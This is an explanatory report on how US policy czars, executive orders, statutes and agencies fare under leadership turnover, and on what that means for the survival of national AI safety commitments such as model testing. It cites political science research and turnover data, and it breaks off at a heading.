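# Leadership Turnover and the Continuity of National AI Policy

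## What a policy czar is and what it means for a policy to last

A policy czar is an official, usually in the White House, whom the US president appoints to coordinate the government's work on one subject across many agencies. The title is informal. Presidents have named czars for war production, energy, drugs, AIDS, cybersecurity and pandemics, and since 2025 for artificial intelligence. Czars work close to the president, and some leave within months. What remains of their policies then varies. Some successors take over working rules, trained staff and a budget, while others inherit little more than a title.

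This is a pressing matter for AI in December 2026 because the United States has changed its AI coordinators several times in two years. On October 4, President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, used the job's usual nickname, "AI czar". The week before, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said that they had signed a voluntary accord, in effect to police themselves. Clayton's successor will inherit that accord and many executive orders, and the president at the time will be free to drop most of them.

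### The word and the disputed count

The word "czar" began as an insult in American politics, as Ben Zimmer recounted in Slate in 2008. In the 1830s a newspaper publisher allied with Andrew Jackson called Nicholas Biddle, president of the Bank of the United States, "Czar Nicholas", and in 1890 Democrats shouted "Czar! Despot! Tyrant!" at House Speaker Thomas Reed for the way he counted a quorum. The word became much less insulting after the Russian Revolution removed the czar in 1917, and headline writers used it for baseball's first commissioner. By then Woodrow Wilson had already put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge of raw materials production, in 1918, and Baruch became known as the "czar of American industry", according to Government Executive (2023). By 1942 Franklin Roosevelt had so many czars that a cartoonist drew those for prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne.

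Journalists hand out the title of czar, so any count depends on who is considered to qualify. In 2009 the television host Glenn Beck listed 32 czars under Barack Obama, and six Republican senators complained that such posts bypassed the Senate's power to confirm officials. Henig (2009), in *Czar Search*, checked Beck's list for the website FactCheck.org. The Senate had confirmed nine of the 32, someone other than the president had appointed eight more, and another seven held jobs that earlier administrations had created. The remaining eight were new, unconfirmed and chosen by Obama. Henig then applied the press's usage to George W. Bush and found 35 positions. For Obama, the website Talking Points Memo counted 23 czars, according to PolitiFact's *McCain says Obama has more czars than Romanovs*, and the conservative group Judicial Watch counted 45, which PolitiFact judged inflated, in part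 because it included the Senate-confirmed secretary of the Navy.

In *The President's czars*, Sollenberger and Rozell (2012) tried to replace press usage with a legal test. According to Law & Liberty's review, *All the President's Czars*, the test defines a czar as an executive official whom the Senate has not confirmed and who has "final decision-making authority" over policies, budgets or rules. A confirmed official can also become a czar if the president adds duties that no statute provides for. The Hoover Institution's review of the book reports that, by this test, Bush had 8 czars instead of 35, and Obama had 20. Sollenberger and Rozell think that such posts violate the separation of powers and that presidents should stop creating them.

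The political scientist James Pfiffner (2009) gave nearly the opposite definition in his Senate testimony, *Presidential use of White House "Czars"*. He defined a czar as a member of the White House staff who coordinates a policy involving several departments, without Senate confirmation or legal authority to decide anything. It is hard to see how one person could satisfy both definitions, at least on paper. The best-known czar, the drug czar, satisfies neither, because the Senate confirms the holder and a statute sets out the duties. Vaughn and Villalobos (2015), who regard czars as a management tool, still give the drug czar a chapter in *Czars in the White House*.

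The broad, everyday sense of "czar" is the useful one for studying how long policies last. Whether Congress created a post and whether the Senate confirmed its holder may well affect how long a policy survives, so a definition that fixed those points in advance would rule out the most informative comparisons. Clayton is a czar in the broad sense, even though the director of national intelligence is a Senate-confirmed post. Sollenberger and Rozell might also count Clayton as a czar if the new duties came with real power to make decisions.

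### How presidents and Congress create the post

A president can appoint a czar without a hearing or a new act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014) explains that the law lets the president hire White House staff to perform whatever official duties the president prescribes. Because a post created this way consists of a person and an assignment, it may cease to exist when that person leaves.

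An executive order, a written presidential instruction to the executive branch, defines the job more clearly. Obama used one to set up a White House Office of Urban Affairs with a director, a list of functions and a reporting line. He placed it in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly. Any later president could close the urban affairs office without asking Congress.

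Congress can instead create a statutory office, which only another act of Congress can abolish. The standard example is the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), which Congress created in 1988. Its director, known as the drug czar, needs Senate confirmation, hires the office's own staff and judges whether agencies' drug-control budgets are adequate for the national strategy, a power called budget certification.

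More unusually, the Treasury secretary created a "pay czar" by regulation during the financial crisis to rule on executive pay at firms the government had bailed out. This official could make binding decisions, which few czars can, but the secretary could dismiss them without notice or cause.

A post can also move from one legal form to another. Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization by executive order in May 1943 and gave it to James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice. Members of Congress worried about how much discretion Byrnes had, and in 1944 they replaced the office with a statutory one whose director needed Senate confirmation and had a two-year term. Relyea (2009) recounts this history in *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent* and notes that the new office was gone by the end of 1946. The statute had not made it permanent, but by then the war and most of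 the office's work were over. The post of "Y2K czar", to which Bill Clinton appointed someone in 1998 to prepare the government's computers for the year 2000, also ended when its work was done. A post that ends because its problem did should not count as a failure of continuity.

### What a czar can do

A czar can call meetings, collect information, advise the president, draft strategies and press agencies to take a common position. Pfiffner explained the limits of the role with a military distinction between line officers, who make decisions that commit people and money, and staff officers, who advise them. White House aides are staff. They can pass on the president's orders but cannot legally give their own, and they do not control the departments' appointments or budgets. If a cabinet secretary refuses to go along, the czar can appeal to the president, though Pfiffner warned that "czars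 can go back to that well only so many times."

The limit comes from the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The Supreme Court has held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under US law must be an officer appointed as the clause requires, and the most senior officers need Senate confirmation. According to the University of Virginia, the law professor John Harrison told Congress in 2009 that it was "extremely doubtful" that anyone on the White House staff could exercise legal authority. Byrnes is the main exception. Roosevelt's 1943 order required every agency involved in war production and supply to carry out Byrnes's directives, but this was wartime, and Roosevelt made a point of backing Byrnes in public.

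Peacetime czars have done less well. Vaughn and Villalobos (2012), in *The Policy Czar Debate*, found as many frustrations and failures as successes among Obama's czars, and judged that the drawbacks had outweighed the benefits. A czar who wants a policy to outlast the job needs someone with legal authority to adopt it: the president in an order, an agency head in a rule, or Congress in a statute or a budget. The Super Intelligence Force includes such people, among them Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. But their powers belong to their own agencies and will pass to their successors.

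### Who fills the post, and for how long

Almost every czar is a political appointee who serves at the pleasure of whoever appointed them and normally leaves by the end of the administration. For a Senate-confirmed post, the president submits a nominee, a committee usually holds a hearing, and the full Senate votes. In the meantime, an acting official, someone the Senate has not confirmed to the post, may fill it. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally allows this for 210 days, and for longer while a nomination is before the Senate. An acting director usually has the office's full legal powers, but because the arrangement is known to be temporary, an agency that dislikes an instruction has some reason to wait. A White House job that doesn't require confirmation is easier to fill, since the president can name a successor the same day, but it is also easier to leave empty.

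Some coordinators are special government employees, temporary federal appointees limited to 130 working days in any 365-day period. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statutory cap on outside earnings for senior political appointees does not apply to them. A president can therefore recruit someone who would not give up a private career, but that person will be only a part-time coordinator.

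### How each kind of policy comes undone

Policies take several legal forms, and the forms differ in who can take them back.

| Form | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A new order, with immediate effect |
| Agency rule | The agency; Congress, if the rule is recent; a court | For the agency, usually a published proposal, public comment and stated reasons |
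| Statute | Congress; a court, if the act is unconstitutional | A new act, with the president's signature or over a veto |
| Appropriation | Congress | Often nothing: most annual funding ends unless Congress renews it |
| Voluntary agreement | Any party | A decision to stop |

These formal routes leave out a good deal. Revoking an order does not cancel everything agencies did under it. After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, he told his advisers, including a new Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, to review the "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that had come out of it, according to the text on the legal website CustomsMobile. Someone then had to deal with each of these separately. Conversely, a rule can stay on the books after an agency stops enforcing it, because a proper repeal may take a year or more.

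An order or a statute usually stays in force until someone acts against it, while annual funding stops unless Congress acts to continue it. Relyea points out that, under a law from the end of the Second World War, an agency more than a year old cannot keep running on money the president allots to it unless Congress has specifically provided for this. A president who creates an office by order must therefore eventually ask Congress to fund it. Congress has also used its control of funding against czars it could not dismiss. In January 2014, much as in December 2011, it barred the use of federal funds for the salaries of four Obama posts, including the White House coordinators for health reform, for energy and climate, and for urban affairs. Obama's budget office objected that presidents may take advice from whomever they like.

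### Safety commitments and four ways to survive

A safety commitment is a duty or promise meant to reduce harm from AI, such as testing a model before release or reporting incidents. Companies made such a promise in the accord that AI executives signed in autumn 2026. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order containing a safety commitment that falls on officials. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order as directing agencies to strengthen their cyber defenses and work with industry on deploying AI securely. The order's section on the most advanced AI models, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", gives the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to act (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Neither commitment needs a vote in Congress to end, since a company can leave the accord by changing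 its mind and the officials' duty can be ended with a president's signature.

A commitment like these can "survive" a change of leadership in four senses. The post responsible for it may still exist. The rule may still be in force. The staff and money may still be there. Or the practice may continue, with companies still handing over models and testers still testing them.

A policy can end while the office that runs it survives, or continue after that office is abolished. Suppose Congress creates a Model Testing Office with a director and forty testers, and the office requires companies to submit each new model 30 days before release. A new president then appoints a director who repeals the rule and assigns the testers to promote AI exports. The policy has ended, although the office keeps its director's post, staff and funding. Suppose instead that the new president persuades Congress to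 abolish the office and let the testers go, but the act moves the rule to the Commerce Department. Companies have long since built the 30 days into their release schedules, and they keep sending their models to the few Commerce officials who check them. The policy remains largely intact without the office.

Outsiders can look up whether a post or rule exists, and budget documents usually show the funding. It is much harder to find out whether anyone still tests the models, and the testing is what reduces harm.

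## Why new leaders undo policies and why some policies survive

Whether companies keep submitting their models for testing depends partly on what they expect the government to do later. A company that expects the requirement to lapse within a year has little reason to build a testing team now. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that such expectations can defeat a government's policy even when nobody leaves office and nobody's goals change. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics called this time-consistency problem the paper's key insight.

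Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, and it can announce that it will never pay for dams. But once houses stand on the plain, dams become the best choice. Builders know this, so they build, and the army's engineers put up the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but a government that always allowed this would get fewer inventions. An AI version might be a promise not to punish companies for the accidents they report. Once the reports are in, a regulator under public pressure has good reason to punish someone. Companies foresee this and report less.

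Kydland and Prescott prove the point with two periods. Call the government's policies π1 and π2, the public's decisions x1 and x2, and the social value of the result S. A government choosing π2 when the second period arrives takes x1 as settled. A government planning from the start would also count the effect of π2 on x1, because people chose x1 while looking ahead. Its calculation contains an extra term:

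(∂x1/∂π2) × [∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)]

The term multiplies how strongly early decisions respond to later policy by the value of those early decisions to society, both directly and through their effect on later decisions (x2). Unless the term is zero, the policy that looks best when the time comes to choose it differs from the one a planner would have committed to in advance. Kydland and Prescott see no mechanism that makes later policymakers take this term into account.

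Turnover makes matters worse because the new officials may also have different goals. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration alters expectations immediately, so companies may cut back their testing teams before the new president signs anything.

### The reversal condition

A new leader undoes an inherited policy when doing so helps them more than it hurts them. They may gain credit for breaking with a rival, but they may also lose votes, face lawsuits, anger constituents and take a small staff away from other work. A policy may survive simply because the new leader likes it, which reveals little about how well it was designed, so the more informative cases are policies that a new leader disliked but left in place.

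Three scholars of American institutions, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, have put the cost into a formula. Writing under a joint pen name, McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, gives the cost of an agency's decision R as:

C(R) = K(P) + f(|R − R0|, P)

Here R0 is the policy that the original coalition agreed on, and P is the amount of procedure that Congress has imposed. K is the burden of making any new decision, and f is an added burden that grows with the decision's distance from the original deal. A new agency head can avoid both burdens by leaving the old rule in place.

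Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an inherited rule makes companies submit models 30 days before release, and the new head wants no waiting period. The head's dislike of a waiting period, in points, is the square of its length in days divided by ten, so 30 days scores 90 and 10 days scores 10. Making a new rule carries a burden of 20 points for staff time and litigation, plus 2 points for each day by which it departs from the old one. The head does best by cutting the period to 10 days, which reduces dislike by 80 points and carries a burden of 60, for a net gain of 20. Cutting it to zero would reduce dislike by 90 points and carry a burden of 80, for a net gain of 10. If Congress then adds procedures that raise the fixed burden from 20 points to 50, no change is worth making, and the 30-day period stays even though the head dislikes it as much as before.

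So disagreement need not end in repeal. A successor may weaken a rule, or put up with it.

### Votes

A president can easily reverse an executive order because doing so requires no one else's vote. But Moe and Howell (1999) explain in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* why Congress has trouble overturning one. The president acts first, and Congress must then get a bill past committees, two floor votes and a veto, while the president has to stop it at only one of those points. Moe and Howell cite a count in which Congress had overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

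Their model places policy on a line, which here runs from 0 for no federal role in AI testing to 100 for strict licensing. Suppose, again with invented positions, that the middle member of Congress is at 40, the president is at 90, and the member whose vote decides whether a veto holds is at 60. The president can move policy to 60 by order and keep it there, because that member will help sustain a veto of any bill that moves it back toward 40. If an order went past 60, the same member would vote to override a veto.

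The same argument applies in the other direction after an election. If the next president is at 10, and the member whose vote would sustain that president's vetoes is at 25, the new president can move policy from 60 to 25 with a signature, even though no seat in Congress has changed hands. A statute at 40 would have been much harder for either president to move.

However, it would still have been possible. Moe and Howell stress that presidents run the agencies, know more than Congress about their work, and can exploit vague or conflicting laws. Congress's strongest check is its control of funding, because a president can't get money by blocking a bill. Even so, a president can pay for a new office from existing funds until it has gained supporters.

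By contrast, Moe (2005) points out in *Power and Political Institutions* that creating a statutory agency takes a strong coalition, but a weaker or quite different coalition can protect it afterward. That coalition only has to stop a repeal.

### Procedures that bind later officials

Most statutes leave details to an agency that the next president's appointees will run. This creates a risk that McNollgast calls political drift, in which an elected official uses influence over the agency to pull policy away from the deal that Congress and an earlier president struck. It differs from agency drift, in which agency officials follow their own preferences.

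McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explain why Congress often can't correct an agency that departs from an agreed policy. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president compromise on a policy, and the agency carries out something else. If any one of the three prefers the agency's version to the compromise, that one will block the correction, even if the agency hides nothing and none of the three has changed its mind. The time to bind the agency is therefore at the start, when nobody knows which way the policy might drift and all three have reason to fear it.

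Procedural requirements help policies survive partly by slowing changes down. An agency that must consult the public first cannot change a rule before Congress has a chance to respond. The groups that the law was meant to benefit learn of the change and can object while the old rule is still in force. McCubbins and colleagues also think that legislators "stack the deck" by giving favored groups a built-in role in the agency's decisions, so that the agency keeps serving those groups after its founders have gone.

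The burden of proof is one of their examples. A drug company must prove its product safe before selling it, whereas the government had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. Under a hostile or idle official, new drugs would wait and manufacturers would demand that the office get back to work, while new chemicals would go on sale and hardly anyone would notice. A duty to test AI models before release would likewise hold up much better under a neglectful successor if release depended on a completed test.

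McNollgast's main case is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which set the basic rules for how federal agencies make regulations. While Franklin Roosevelt was president, New Deal Democrats left their agencies largely unconstrained, and Roosevelt vetoed a 1940 bill that would have restricted them. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead, Harry Truman looked weak, and a Republican might well win the presidency in 1948. Democrats also no longer feared the courts, because Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices. So they voted for the kind of constraints they had opposed, to "hard wire" the New Deal. Republicans would need both houses of Congress and the presidency to repeal it. When Ronald Reagan's appointees tried to roll back regulations 35 years later, the courts obstructed them.

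The theory fits the timing well, but motive is hard to prove. Most legal scholars have regarded the act as an uncontroversial tidying of existing practice. It passed without a recorded vote, so McNollgast's statistical test uses votes on the failed 1940 bill instead. Republicans and southern Democrats also supported the act, for their own reasons.

There is also evidence that procedures can favor a policy's opponents over the people it is meant to help. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla examined the comment process when Medicare changed how it paid doctors and found that the agency responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Companies facing an AI testing rule would presumably file more comments than the people the rule protects.

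### What insulation costs

Terry Moe, who also co-wrote the work on unilateral action, described how protecting an agency from future opponents can make it less effective in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. The graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Moe* quote its central claim: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Groups that win a political fight know they may lose the next one, so they ask for detailed mandates, professional staff, few political appointees, a safe location within the government and decisions that courts can review. Some of these features make the agency clumsier, but the winners accept that in order to protect it.

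Their opponents also take part in the negotiations. They want appeals, delays, required studies and easy access for politicians, because they benefit when the agency works badly. Presidents then add their own controls. In Moe's account, the federal workplace safety agency began with rigid requirements that labor unions demanded and a fragmented structure that business obtained in exchange.

Congress might likewise create an AI testing office that is hard to abolish and not very good at testing. Moe adds that the choices made at an agency's founding normally last longer and matter more than later ones, so a bad bargain at the start does lasting harm.

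### Beneficiaries, staff and sunk investment

Formal protection may matter less than what people do once a policy is in force. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the main lesson of his book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted." The reforms that last tend to create groups of people with something to lose from repeal. This is one form of policy feedback, which Béland and colleagues define in *Policy Feedback* as the ways existing policies shape later politics.

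Airline deregulation is the classic example of a reform that lasted. After Congress freed fares and routes in 1978, carriers rebuilt their networks around hubs, new airlines entered, and the board that had set fares closed. Reversing the reform would have severely disrupted a working industry. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but no group made comparable investments that depended on it, and later Congresses added new breaks.

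According to Patashnik and Zelizer, Lyndon Johnson trusted that older Americans would mobilize to protect Medicare, and they did. But some of the program's sponsors had hoped it would expand to other groups, and it did not. Having many beneficiaries also does not reliably protect a program. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress enlarged benefits for millions of people, but most of the increases expired, and a few years later Congress cut several of the underlying programs further.

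AI safety commitments are at a disadvantage when leaders change, because testing protects almost everyone a little and people who avoid an accident seldom know it. The most likely defenders are firms that sell testing services, insurers, and AI companies that have already paid to comply and don't want a rival to escape the expense. Those AI companies may defend a rule because it keeps competitors out, so their support is weak evidence that the rule is good.

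Trained staff can help a policy survive. Professionals tend to resist political interference, as Moe observed, and they can show a new appointee what would go wrong without them. But a determined successor may dismiss a team in weeks. The larger effect comes later, when an official who wants to restore the policy has to recruit and train a new team from scratch. A leader who expects hostile successors therefore has reason to place expertise in several institutions, including some outside the government.

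### How the risks multiply

Repeated turnover lowers a commitment's chance of survival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a commitment has a 0.9 probability of surviving each change of coordinator and a 0.6 probability of surviving a change of president. Its probability of surviving four changes of coordinator and one of president is 0.9⁴ × 0.6, or about 0.39. If a statute raises its probability of surviving the change of president to 0.9, the overall probability rises to about 0.59.

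Four coordinator departures, each of which looks harmless, together end about a third of such commitments. The change of president is still the largest single risk. If every coordinator kept the commitment, its chance of surviving would be 0.60, barely higher than with the statute and coordinators as unreliable as before.

The multiplication assumes that the changes are independent, which is doubtful. Coordinators appointed by the same president usually share that president's views, so the four risks may reduce to the single risk that the president is hostile to the commitment. Commitments also vary in sturdiness. Suppose half survive each change of coordinator with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81. The average at the first change is still 0.9, but 70 percent survive four changes instead of 66 percent, because the fragile ones are usually dropped early and the survivors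 are mostly robust. The risk can also change over time. It may fall if companies invest more each year, which raises the cost of reversal, or rise if each departure takes some experienced staff with it, so that the fifth coordinator inherits a commitment nobody remembers how to carry out.

Political scientists have measured survival rates for real orders and agencies, and these should replace the invented figures wherever they fit.

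### Should a government bind its successors?

A good reason to let new leaders undo policies is that voters who reject a president's AI policy are entitled to see it change. Moe's 2005 essay argues that people can walk away from a private contract they dislike, but the losers in a political fight must live under the winners' institutions unless they leave the country. If an agency is insulated from political control, the losers may have to live under it even after they win an election.

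In their time-consistency argument, Kydland and Prescott show that a government does better by committing to a rule, but they assume a fixed social goal on which everyone agrees. They do not show that a government should commit its successors to a goal the successors reject. Anyone who uses their result to defend a lasting AI policy also has to argue either that both parties share the policy's goal, such as avoiding a catastrophe, or that companies and testers need a stable rule more than the best one.

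Procedural requirements still allow a new U.S. administration to repeal a rule, and to repeal a statute if its party also wins Congress. Winning only the presidency is a weak mandate for erasing a law that the House, Senate and president made together. But the same procedures can let a minority with one veto keep a law in force long after most voters have turned against it.

Early mistakes are a more serious worry in AI than in most fields. A rule might require testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that threshold could soon be wrong. If founding choices last longest, so will early mistakes. As a partial answer, McCubbins and colleagues recommend writing the policy itself into law where Congress can state what it wants, but not where the right policy depends on knowledge that keeps changing. There, Congress can fix who must take part and what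 the agency must show before it changes course. For AI, this suggests a lasting duty to test and to publish reasons, with thresholds that officials can revise. This approach would still favor the companies and advocacy groups that took part when Congress wrote the law.

An order is also faster than a bill: a coordinator working from an order can start on the day of appointment, while a bill may take years and attract the crippling amendments Moe describes. In an emergency, that speed probably outweighs everything else. The advantage shrinks when the policy needs other people to spend money, because a company deciding whether to hire a testing team for five years will notice that the next president can quickly end the policy.

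## What statistical studies find about orders, agencies and appointees

New presidents leave most of their predecessors' executive orders in place. Presidents signed roughly 6,500 orders between 1937 and January 2021, and *Executive Action that Lasts*, by the political scientists Lowande and Poznansky, counts about 1,600 revocations, or about one for every four orders.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because many orders deal with matters that a successor would have little reason to revoke, such as naming buildings after John F. Kennedy or setting aside land in Nevada for target practice. Successors have more reason to revoke an order that carries a president's AI policy, so it helps to know which orders presidents revoke, and when.

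### Executive orders

Statisticians describe records like these with a survival curve and a hazard rate. The survival curve gives the share of orders still in force at each age, so it starts at 100 percent and can only fall. The hazard rate is, among orders that have lasted to a given age, the share that presidents revoke in the next period. Leaving out ceremonial orders, Lowande and Poznansky put the chance of revocation during the next full presidential term at 11 percent. The curve therefore falls to about 89 percent by the end of that term.

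An order's chance of being revoked must fall with age. About 1,900 of the orders are Franklin Roosevelt's, and nearly all of them had been through at least 19 later terms by January 2021. If the chance of revocation stayed at 11 percent a term, only 11 percent of them (0.89¹⁹) would still be in force. Roosevelt's orders alone would then account for about 1,700 revocations, more than presidents have made of all orders combined. An order that survives its first few terms is fairly safe, though sometimes only because it no longer has any effect.

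Some orders also start with a lower hazard of revocation than others. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined why, using data from 1937 to 2013. According to student notes on the paper (Knowt, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*), the hazard was 20 percent lower for orders signed under divided government, when the other party held at least one house of Congress. It was 30 percent lower for orders that rested on a recent statute, and 24 percent lower for foreign policy than for domestic policy. Thrower explains the effect of divided government by arguing that a president facing a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which successors mind less.

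A 30 percent cut in the hazard raises the share of orders that survive by much less than 30 percentage points. In the kind of model Thrower used, if the hazard is multiplied by 0.7, the surviving share becomes the original share to the power 0.7. If 75 percent of ordinary orders survive a given stretch of years, about 82 percent of those resting on a recent statute would survive it, as would about 79 percent of those from a period of divided government.

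Even these modest differences may not be real. Lowande and Poznansky reran the analysis after correcting the data, which had credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. Thrower's original model still gave similar results, but by changing the set of control variables they could make most of the effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The most consistent effect was that of disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one who inherited it. Lowande and Poznansky suspect that the results are unstable partly because presidents revoke orders in batches. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called those orders "obsolete or inactive", so revoking them was routine cleanup and is weak evidence of how presidents treat policies they dislike.

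Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked the simpler question of whether an order lasted through the next full term. The chance of revocation rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the president who signed the order did so while their own party controlled Congress. These results suggest that an average order has roughly an 85 percent chance of surviving a term under the opposing party.

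Their own contribution was to separate out orders whose effects are hard to reverse because the order itself releases, moves or assigns government property or people. About 41 percent of all orders were of this kind, and presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of them, compared with 30 percent of the rest. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama recalled grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles that the Pentagon had passed on to police forces. The Pentagon scrapped most of what came back, so Donald Trump's revocation of the order in 2017 made no practical difference to what the police had.

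An order that creates a task force usually falls in the more exposed group, because a task force is typically made up of existing officials who meet and make recommendations. This would include an order creating a body like the Super Intelligence Force. By the same logic, a published test of an AI model is hard to take back, but a requirement to test models every year depends on officials who are willing to keep doing it.

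Presidents can also amend an order instead of revoking it. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders counted in more than one group. Fewer than 1 percent of the amendments came close to rewriting an order, so a count of revocations probably includes most of the big reversals.

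The manuscript also shows that new presidents revoke or amend few orders at the start. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in 2001 and amended eight. Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009 and amended four, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017 and amended two. These short lists contain the orders a new president most wants to be seen ending. The rule that bars US aid to foreign groups providing abortions has been imposed or lifted at every change of party in the White House since Clinton took office. Trump's list in January 2025 included Joe Biden's AI order. The 85 percent average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to an order that is likely to be on such a list.

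### Agencies and programs

David Lewis, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, studied US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and concluded in 2002 that politicians had closed many of them. Agencies lasted longer if they were established by statute or had some insulation from political control. He developed this finding in a 2003 book on agency design.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used agencies from the same period to estimate how the risk of closure changes with an agency's age. The risk was highest five years after an agency began. In their model, politicians learn about an agency only from rare events, so they take some years to judge it. Politicians were less likely to close agencies under divided government and, perhaps surprisingly, when the deficit was high. An agency that a president sets up in the first year of a term would face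 its highest risk early in the next term, possibly under a different president.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic program that began between 1971 and 2003. They reported in 2010 that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly influenced how long programs lasted and how much money they received. A midterm election may therefore matter nearly as much as a presidential one for an AI safety commitment that depends on annual funding.

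Congress mostly legislates for offices that already have broad support, which would protect them anyway. Lewis's survival rates alone therefore don't show how much of the advantage of statutory offices comes from the statute, and they aren't enough reason to put everything in one.

The evidence on insulation is also old. A common form of insulation is removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for causes stated in law. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) reports that Trump fired or tried to fire 18 board and commission members with this protection in his first year back in office. An estimate based on data from 1946 to 1997 applies today only if such rules still work roughly as they did then.

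### Vacant posts

An agency can keep its statute and budget but have no confirmed leader. At any given time, 30 percent or more of the leadership jobs in Cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024).

Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, combined vacancy records from Trump's first term with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agencies. They found that ratings were about one standard deviation lower where a post had been empty for three or four years than in agencies that had confirmed leaders throughout. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an agency from the middle of the ranking to about the 16th percentile.

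They think the most likely causes are that temporary leaders plan less far ahead, morale suffers, and outsiders who matter to the agency invest less in it. A company deciding whether to hire testers would be one of those outsiders.

People who work under a temporary boss may be gloomier about their agency. Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, therefore asked federal executives to rate other agencies that they worked with closely, and vacancies were still associated with lower ratings. Even with outside ratings, a president's neglect could explain both the vacancy and the poor performance, because a president who dislikes an agency may leave its top job empty and neglect it in other ways too.

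Acting officials fill some of these gaps. The legal scholar O'Connell concludes that they generally hurt agency performance and accountability. All of this evidence concerns Senate-confirmed posts, which most White House czars don't hold. It applies to czars indirectly, because they depend on agencies to carry out the policies they coordinate.

### How fast appointees leave

Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution maintains the standard count of White House turnover, which covers the "A Team", the most senior staff in the Executive Office of the President, but not Cabinet secretaries. She identified its members from the *National Journal*'s lists of key officials, which ran from 1981 to 2009, and has used press reports for later presidents. In April 2026 the team had 68 members, of whom 22 had left or been promoted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high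 turnover rate in second term* (2026). By June 17 turnover had reached 37 percent, or about 25 people, according to Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026).

Turnover on Trump's A Team was lower in the first year of his second term than in 2017, but still higher than in Reagan's or Obama's first year. NPR's *Less personnel drama but still sky high turnover* (2026) reported that it was 35 percent in 2017 and just under 30 percent in 2025. According to the Daily Herald, the first-year figure was 17 percent for Reagan and 9 percent for Obama.

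Brookings counts each post once, so a job that changes hands four times in two years adds no more to the total than a job that changes hands once. The measure therefore understates repeated turnover of the kind seen among the AI coordinators. It also counts promotions as departures, which can overstate the disruption to policy, since an official who moves to a more senior job nearby may continue to protect it.

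The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that wants fewer political appointees, found in *Quick exits* that 934 appointees who did not need Senate confirmation had left the government in the first 18 months of Trump's second term. Nearly 45 percent of them had served less than a year. A companion report, *Quiet Chaos*, counted 27 Senate-confirmed officials who had left Cabinet departments over the same period. They made up 11.4 percent of the total, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's second administration experiences highest turnover in recent history*.

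| Group | Period | Departures | Earlier presidents at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior White House staff | First year | Just under 30% | Trump's first term 35%, Reagan 17%, Obama 9% |
| Senate-confirmed officials in Cabinet departments | First 18 months | 27 (11.4%) | Trump's first term 11 |
| Appointees who need no confirmation | First 18 months | 934 (24.6%) | Trump's first term 592 (28.3%), Biden 432 (18.4%), Obama 426 (20.4%) |

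The record in the last row is for the number of people who left, which is so high partly because Trump has made so many appointments. A larger share of appointees left in his first term. The Partnership for Public Service also notes that its data miss anyone who changed jobs inside the administration, so posts turn over faster than these figures suggest.

Commerce lost 32.4 percent of these appointees, the highest rate of any Cabinet department. The department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The career Senior Executive Service, whose permanent managers would normally carry a policy from one appointee to the next, is also at its smallest in at least 25 years.

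These counts measure how often a policy comes under a new boss, but not how much risk each change poses to the policy, because they don't include what happened to the policies the officials were working on.

### Judging czars

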